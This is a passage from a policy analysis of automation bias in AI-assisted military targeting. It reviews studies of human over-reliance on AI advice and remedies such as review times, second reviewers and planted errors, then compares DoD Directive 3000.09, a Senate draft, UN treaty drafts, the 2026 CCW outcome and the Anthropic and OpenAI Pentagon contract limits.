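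Medical results are also mixed. Romeo and Conti describe a study of radiologists and cardiologists in which doctors who saw the AI's answer before deciding made better diagnoses overall but were misled more when the AI was wrong. Among doctors who decided first, some clung to their own answer when the AI disagreed, and others trusted the AI too much once it had agreed with them.

Deciding before seeing the robot's advice also did little to help the participants in Holbrook's drone simulation, who had only a fading memory of the images to consult when the robot disagreed. An interface that asks operators for a first decision should therefore keep the video and reference pictures available when the advice appears.

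### Uncertainty, contrary evidence and explanations

Software can display a confidence level with each label, so that operators know where to focus. The figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the labels marked "70%" are right in the place where the force is using them. A model trained without examples of snow may give wrong labels with high confidence in snowy terrain. In the carbohydrate experiment, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone.

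Warning operators that the software makes mistakes may help more. In a study of hiring decisions that Romeo and Conti describe, participants who knew about possible errors checked more thoroughly, whereas stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. But Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot even though it had told them it could be wrong. An officer also can't work out from a general warning which of the day's 80 targets to doubt.

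Showing operators contrary evidence can keep them judging. An interface might show an officer earlier vehicles that looked like the one she is assessing, some of which were launchers and some tankers, and leave the decision to her. This also gives her no answer to copy. Researchers tried a similar design with 16 orthopedists looking for spinal fractures, and Romeo and Conti report that it encouraged reflection. But the study was small, and the orthopedists did not face an adversary using decoys.

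*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who never check readily available contrary evidence from people who know of it and follow the machine anyway. A better display can help only the first group. Before the strike on the school in Minab, officials reportedly ignored alerts about outdated intelligence, and a brighter alert would probably not have changed their minds. A rule blocking the strike until a named person had resolved the alert might have, if resolving it took more than a click.

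Explanations can help people judge recommendations, but they can also increase misplaced trust. Radiologists who saw heatmaps of what the AI had focused on read mammograms more accurately when the AI was right, but tended to over-diagnose when it was wrong, probably because they neglected the rest of the image. Other studies in the review found that complicated explanations overloaded people and very simple ones misled them most. By contrast, Israeli military personnel evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully when they received explanations.

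These results may be compatible. In an experiment with mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check. An officer has nothing to check if the software shows only "93% match". If it marks the wheels and cab that led to its label and puts a reference picture beside them, she can find a mistake in seconds.

### Second reviewers, waiting times and planted errors

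Romeo and Conti describe no test of a second human reviewer, but a simple calculation shows when one would help. In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, with a wrongful strike counted as 20 times as bad as a missed target, the operator who caught half of the errors but was often wrongly suspicious did more harm (109) than refusing everything (90). If an equally fallible colleague must also approve each strike, and their mistakes are independent, 2.5 wrongful strikes go ahead and the pair refuses 17.1 good targets. The total harm is then about 67, which is less than that of either the single operator or refusing everything.

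If the colleague follows the first reviewer, the harm goes back to 109. To be independent, the two must not see each other's decisions and should, if possible, use different sources, because two officers who consult the same ten-year-old database entry will make the same mistake.

A minimum review time gives an officer the chance to think. Studies in the review found that people with more time were better able to move away from the AI's suggestion. A minimum also limits the number of strikes, which commanders otherwise tend to increase when software saves time. An officer approving 80 targets an hour would drop to 12 if each needed at least five minutes. But nobody can make her spend those minutes examining the target. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests an extra click or a disclaimer for general AI tools, but these are weaker than a minimum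 review time, because anyone who clicks 80 times an hour will soon make the extra click automatically.

Planted errors are recommendations that supervisors know to be wrong and mix in with real ones. Their main benefit is that operators learn whether they judged correctly, which they often can't tell from a burned-out truck. They also make errors common enough to look for. If a system is right 99% of the time and each check takes five minutes, an operator comes across an error about every eight hours. Planting four errors in every hundred recommendations shortens that to about 100 minutes. Live use is risky, because a planted target must never reach a weapon, and operators who know that a safeguard exists may check less carefully. The review describes no test of planted errors on working crews either, so it makes sense to start with exercises.

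### Automation that adjusts to workload

Puscas describes proposals for interfaces that monitor the operator as well as the weapon. When eye movements or other physical signals indicated overload, the software would take over some tasks or request help with others. Researchers have used eye tracking in air traffic control simulations to measure the effort of reading cluttered weather displays. Military use of such signals is still mostly exploratory.

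Having software take over tasks when an operator is busy fits the finding that people rely more on automation when they are overloaded. But if the software takes over identification, she loses awareness of the targets when she most needs it. She must also keep track of which tasks are hers. Puscas cites research on partly automated cars, where crashes occurred because drivers thought the car was doing more than it was. A safer response to overload would be to slow the flow of new recommendations, if the threat allows it.

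Underload, or having too little to do, also needs a response. A British defense study that Puscas cites suggests having operators search for particular objects or investigate anomalies, and one specialist she interviewed insisted that such tasks be meaningful. Pressing a button every ten minutes when prompted, for example, shows only that the operator is awake.

### What organizations teach their operators

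*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organizations, and illustrates each with a case.

The study uses Tesla's driver assistance as its case about users. American regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla responded with a software update for two million cars that added alerts but no driver training. The study recommends qualification standards for users.

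The study compares two approaches to airliner design. Airbus software keeps pilots within fixed limits, while Boeing lets them override its warnings. Both approaches have good safety records when pilots know what to expect. But Boeing added software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. A targeting tool that used to flag vehicles could surprise its users in the same way if it started recommending strikes after an update.

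The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have similar automatic functions, but Army guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics said Patriot training consisted of rote drills. The Navy had several sailors help identify each radar track, and a 1991 manual warned them that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be faulty. These differences make it plausible that organizations can teach operators either to rely on automation or to doubt it. The comparison is not controlled, since ships and land batteries work in different surroundings, and the Navy's approach did not prevent it from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655.

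A remedy also has to address the actual cause of the error. Puscas attributes that disaster partly to a confusing display and too much trust in Aegis. But the crew misread or misreported correct data, so teaching them to doubt the machine more would probably not have helped. Training them to check reports against the instruments while under stress might have helped.

### Whether training works

West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they also differed from the civilians in skill, knowledge of AI and when they took the test. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. A proper test would train a randomly chosen half of a class first, then compare the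 two halves before the other half is trained and again some months later.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from an AI's mistakes. When the AI gave wrong assessments of mammograms, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%. In a small experiment, students judging loans relied less on wrong advice if they had been given background knowledge about lending. Both results suggest that an officer needs to know launchers and tankers at least as well as she knows the software.

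The order of lessons may also matter. In another study in the review, people who first saw a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underrated it. A course that opens with the manufacturer's best demonstration may therefore lead operators to rely on the system too much. Puscas adds that software that keeps learning can change until the operators' training no longer matches it.

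Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, want training to develop character and intuition as well as technical knowledge. They argue that a good officer sees what a situation calls for in ways that no set of rules can capture. Sharkey distrusts such quick, intuitive judgments. Both can be right about different officers, because intuition improves with experience only if people find out when they were wrong. In targeting they often don't find out, so they have to do much of their practice in simulations where the instructor knows the answer.

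Devitt proposes simulation for weapons that act too fast or too slowly for people to follow. Commanders would replay a missile defense battle in slow motion, or compress weeks of an underwater patrol, and work through each decision. They would then write an "advance control directive", modeled on the instructions that patients leave for their medical care. This lets commanders deliberate in advance at a pace they can follow, but the directive can cover only situations they thought of.

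### Measuring judgment in an exercise

An exercise can measure operators' judgment if its organizers know the right answers and include cases that the software gets wrong. Four measures together give a reasonable assessment of that judgment.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors detected | Insert wrong recommendations, and real targets that the software fails to flag | Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones |
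| Sound advice rejected | Count final decisions that refuse a correct recommendation | Counting people who already agreed with the advice as having rejected it |
| Time spent on ambiguous cases | Compare it with the same operator's time on clear cases | Time spent waiting or distracted |
| Ability to state reasons | Ask what supports the decision and what would change it, before revealing the answer | Fluent reasons invented afterwards |

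Organizers of a training exercise can test an officer's stated reason for a decision by changing the fact it relies on. If she says she approved a strike because the road was empty, they can show her the same scene with a bus on the road and see whether she still approves. Software logs can also record whether she opened the evidence against the system's recommendation, so the organizers can tell whether she failed to look or looked and deferred to the system anyway.

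A raw override rate, the share of recommendations that an operator rejects, is much easier to collect but proves as little as an approval rate. It equals

*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*,

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the operator rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that the operator rejects. The rate therefore changes with the software as well as with the operator. An operator who rejects 8 of 10 wrong recommendations and 2 of 90 right ones has an override rate of 10%. If the software improves from 90% to 99% accuracy and she judges exactly as well as before, her rate falls to 3%. A commander might mistake this for complacency, and if he then demanded more overrides, she could comply by rejecting good recommendations.

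Small exercises cannot measure an individual operator's performance precisely. An operator who catches 8 of 10 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. For one who catches 32 of 40, the range is still about 64% to 91%. Results for a whole crew or procedure will usually be more reliable.

Wood and Rebera would add that many of the qualities that matter cannot be quantified. An officer may catch every planted error and still miss that a lawful attack is a bad idea, so low scores are more informative than high ones. Reflexive approval develops over months of mostly correct recommendations, and a test on the last day of a training course will probably miss it. Crews therefore also need unannounced tests after they have used the system for months.

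## What laws, directives and treaty drafts require

A commander in a hurry can drop waiting times, second reviewers and planted errors unless a rule requires them. Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must verify targets and weigh civilian harm, but the law sets no minimum time for examining a target and no limit on how far a weapon may search on its own. The United States has covered some of what the law leaves out with orders to its own forces, while many other states want a treaty.

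### The American directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Because this rule covers design, a missile that lets an officer study a target for an hour complies with it even if the officer takes only five seconds. The directive separately requires people who authorize or operate such weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and within the law.

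Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Trained operators must be able to easily understand the interface, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must also write doctrine for each weapon and train people to use it.

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them before formal development, and a similar panel must approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects.

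The directive bans no class of weapon and sets no limit on search areas, flight times or approvals per hour. According to the Lieber Institute essay on the American position, commanders and operators must in practice be able to intervene in a weapon's functions and override them when necessary. That goes further than the directive, which treats operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon and allows other kinds to attack with nobody able to stop them, provided they stay within the time and area the commander intended.

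*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The government had published no update by late September, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

On 10 June, the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense policy act that would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This is a stronger duty than building weapons that allow judgment. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or end an attack, send controllers adequate monitoring data, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses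 in one place, much as Deveraux proposed.

The draft does not define "appropriate" either, though its list of features gives the word some meaning. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that these systems work against adaptive enemies, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. In July these provisions were still a committee's proposal and needed the votes of both chambers and the president's signature to become law.

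### How the treaty draft lost "human control"

The UN group of experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting elements of a possible treaty. Its 18 December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law.

The draft listed ways to achieve this. A human in a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations. States should limit which types of target a weapon can engage by itself, where, for how long and how many times. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, and it should have an off switch, a self-destruct mechanism or something similar. The draft's only line on automation bias was that states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible,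 automation bias", and it named no measures. Elsewhere it recommended understandable interfaces and training in what the weapons can and cannot do, which the American directive already requires.

Nearly all of this was phrased as what states "should" do, but the United States still objected to the central term, "human control". At the session of 2–6 March 2026, its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, an account from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports that many delegations thought this wording too weak to protect civilians.

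In the American phrase, "good faith" and "care" are different requirements. An officer who sincerely trusts the software can approve every target in good faith without weighing any of them. Requiring care could rule that out, if care means checking what one reasonably can. The proposal did not specify any checks, so each state would decide what care requires.

Four more versions followed the December draft, according to the document list of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. On 1 September, a Human Rights Watch representative urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control" (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The final report, adopted on 4 September, seems to attach it only to judgment. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spoke of "control and human judgment" when he presented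 the report a week later, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Turkish delegation had used the same words on the last day of the talks. Readers could take "control" in this phrase to include control by software, and the phrase avoids the term that the United States had rejected.

Larger changes came in that last session. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports the Washington Post's finding that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. They removed the requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced changes, some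 of them fundamental, at the last minute.

The chair had already deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. It is less clear whether the line on automation bias survived. On 3 September Armenia welcomed safeguards on bias in the revised draft, and the chair later said that the final report contains a broad range of measures to reduce risk, but neither mentioned automation bias by name.

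The report created no obligations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon.

### The conference of November 2026

The experts sent their report to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Jurist names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of this group. It also cites a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on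 the basis of the experts' text.

The United States preferred voluntary norms and objected to the term "human control". Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. In September it called human control important for compliance with the law, but it wants each state to choose the form that control takes. Both positions leave the decision with national governments.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the final night of talks. The protocol first became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both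 had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Løvold, who favors a treaty, thinks states that are serious about protecting people will have to seek one elsewhere. Negotiating elsewhere would avoid the veto, as it did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. But the United States and Russia never joined that treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

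### Contract limits at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons operating without human oversight. In early 2026, while diplomats in Geneva were arguing over similar wording, the Pentagon pressed the company to change these terms, insisting on access for "any lawful use".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and that the necessary oversight mechanisms "don't exist today". Better models and oversight would in time remove this objection, but not Schwarz and Renic's claim that no machine should decide to kill. The government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

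Under the wording Varella quotes, OpenAI's system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". The limit therefore applies only where such a requirement exists. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgment but imposes no general duty of human control, and American diplomats refused to accept the term "human control" a few days after the agreement. Read literally, the clause might exclude very little. The Pentagon could also read "human control" loosely enough to cover what the directive requires, but then the contract adds a company's promise to rules that already bind the armed forces.

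Anthropic's limit was stricter, but it covered only fully autonomous weapons. Staff could still use Claude within Maven to draft courses of action for officers to approve, and US forces kept using the model in the war on Iran after the dispute. Neither company's limit sets a minimum time for officers to review a target that software has proposed.

### Three cases

Applying these formulas to the same three cases makes their differences easier to see. In the first case below, a crew approves targets from a decision-support system every few seconds, and homing missiles strike them. In the second, a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while sailors watch. In the third, a commander releases a drone that searches 100 square kilometers for military vehicles for up to six hours without a radio link.

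The last row adds two provisions that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

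| Formula | Crew approving every few seconds | Gun firing automatically | Drone in a bounded area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed if the weapon's design leaves room for judgment; no senior review | Allowed; no senior review | Allowed after senior review, with limits on time and area |
| Senate committee's draft | Doubtful, because personnel must actually exercise judgment | Allowed | Not allowed without a link for supervision |
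| "Good faith human judgement and care" | Depends on what "care" requires | Allowed | Allowed if the commander considered the area honestly and carefully |
| Treaty draft of December 2025 | Not covered | Allowed | Allowed with limits on targets, time and area, and a self-destruct mechanism |
| The same draft with the ICRC provisions | Not covered | Allowed | Allowed only against objects such as tanks, never against people or ordinary trucks |

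The treaty draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator". Clicking to approve a target counts as an intervention, so the draft leaves out crews who approve targets this way. Its duty to reduce automation bias would therefore cover a sailor watching an automatic gun but not an officer approving 80 targets an hour, where the danger of such bias is greater.

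The final report partly changes this. On 4 September, the chair recorded the group's understanding that what matters is what a system can do. An air defense battery that can fire by itself would then count as an autonomous weapon even when its crew approves every shot. A homing missile would still not count, however quickly an officer accepts the targets it receives from Maven.

The deleted requirement for human review of targets might not have helped much here either, because an officer could claim that five seconds was a review unless the rule said what a review must include. The strongest constraint on this crew is an older rule that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. If nobody else has checked a fixed building, a five-second check does not meet that standard, whether a state prefers to speak of judgment, control or care. The Senate committee's draft would usefully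 add to this by requiring the Pentagon to make sure that people exercise judgment and to keep records that could show whether they did.

The gun passes every test in the table, because its limits are narrow and the sailors can switch it off. It is still an autonomous weapon under the final report, since the group rejected proposals to define these weapons by their purpose. A strict rule that a person must review each target before an attack would have caused problems, because the crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. States would have had to make an exception or count the decision to switch the gun on as the review. So the United States and Russia had one good reason to change that provision, though an exception for defense against missiles would have solved the problem.

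The requirements that a weapon be "predictable" and "reliable" matter more when crews use automatic defenses in less suitable places, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. A duty to show that the system was predictable among so many friendly aircraft would have led people to examine that problem before the war.

The texts differ most on the drone. The Senate committee's draft requires that controllers be able to supervise it and receive monitoring data, which is impossible without a communications link. The December draft accepts self-destruction as an alternative to an off switch, so a drone with a six-hour timer could comply and still attack after a ceasefire. The same drone could also comply with the American directive if the commander intended a six-hour search. None of the texts states how large a bounded area may be.

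The ICRC provisions would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A gas station's propane tanks are not, so the provisions would have prohibited Russia from sending an autonomous drone against the tanks in Zaporizhzhia, even if the army's use of the station's fuel had made it a lawful target for other weapons. The definitions are less helpful in that case. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and that a weapon is autonomous if it picks its own targets from a category. The American directive makes almost the same distinction, and propane tanks at one named gas station could fall on either side of it.

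### A flexible standard or a fixed minimum

The United States argues for flexibility first because weapons vary. The Lieber Institute essay points out that a defensive system facing a swarm of drones may need less human input at the moment of use than a munition searching a city. A threshold strict enough for the munition would make the defensive system unusable. American delegates also argue that existing law requires judgment where it matters most, and that fixed limits would put their forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them.

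The first argument is convincing against any rule that prescribes the same amount of human involvement everywhere, but not against a minimum requirement. A state can require more judgment in a city than at sea and still forbid a few things in both. The argument about enemies has some merit, though American forces already accept the law on distinction and proportionality whether or not their enemies obey it.

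The case for a fixed minimum is that flexible standards can weaken under pressure. The Lieber Institute essay defends the American approach in general but concedes that the accounts from Gaza cast doubt on it. When a system proposes tens of thousands of targets, the judgment people exercise can shrink until little is left, with no clear point at which it stops being "appropriate." A ban on certain targets is much easier to apply because an inspector can check a weapon's target list.

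The ICRC gives further reasons for its ban on targeting people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Such weapons could also spread to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort, and to criminals and terrorists. The ICRC would limit targets to military objects, such as tanks, because the status of other objects can change. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be taking people to work in the afternoon.

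Under these limits, an army could not send autonomous drones against attacking infantry or the pickup trucks that many armed groups fight from. It could still attack them with weapons for which a person selects the target, so the limits would weaken it most where the enemy jams the radio links between operators and weapons, as in Ukraine. Armies at war are therefore likely to resist the limits most when autonomous weapons are most useful to them.

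A minimum of this kind would not affect the first case, the crew approving targets every few seconds. A rule for that crew would have to govern what people do before they click. The Lieber Institute essay suggests minimum review protocols, more explainable software and stricter control for riskier functions. A protocol could set a minimum review time for each type of target, with a long minimum for a building that has stood for decades and none for a missile about to hit a ship.
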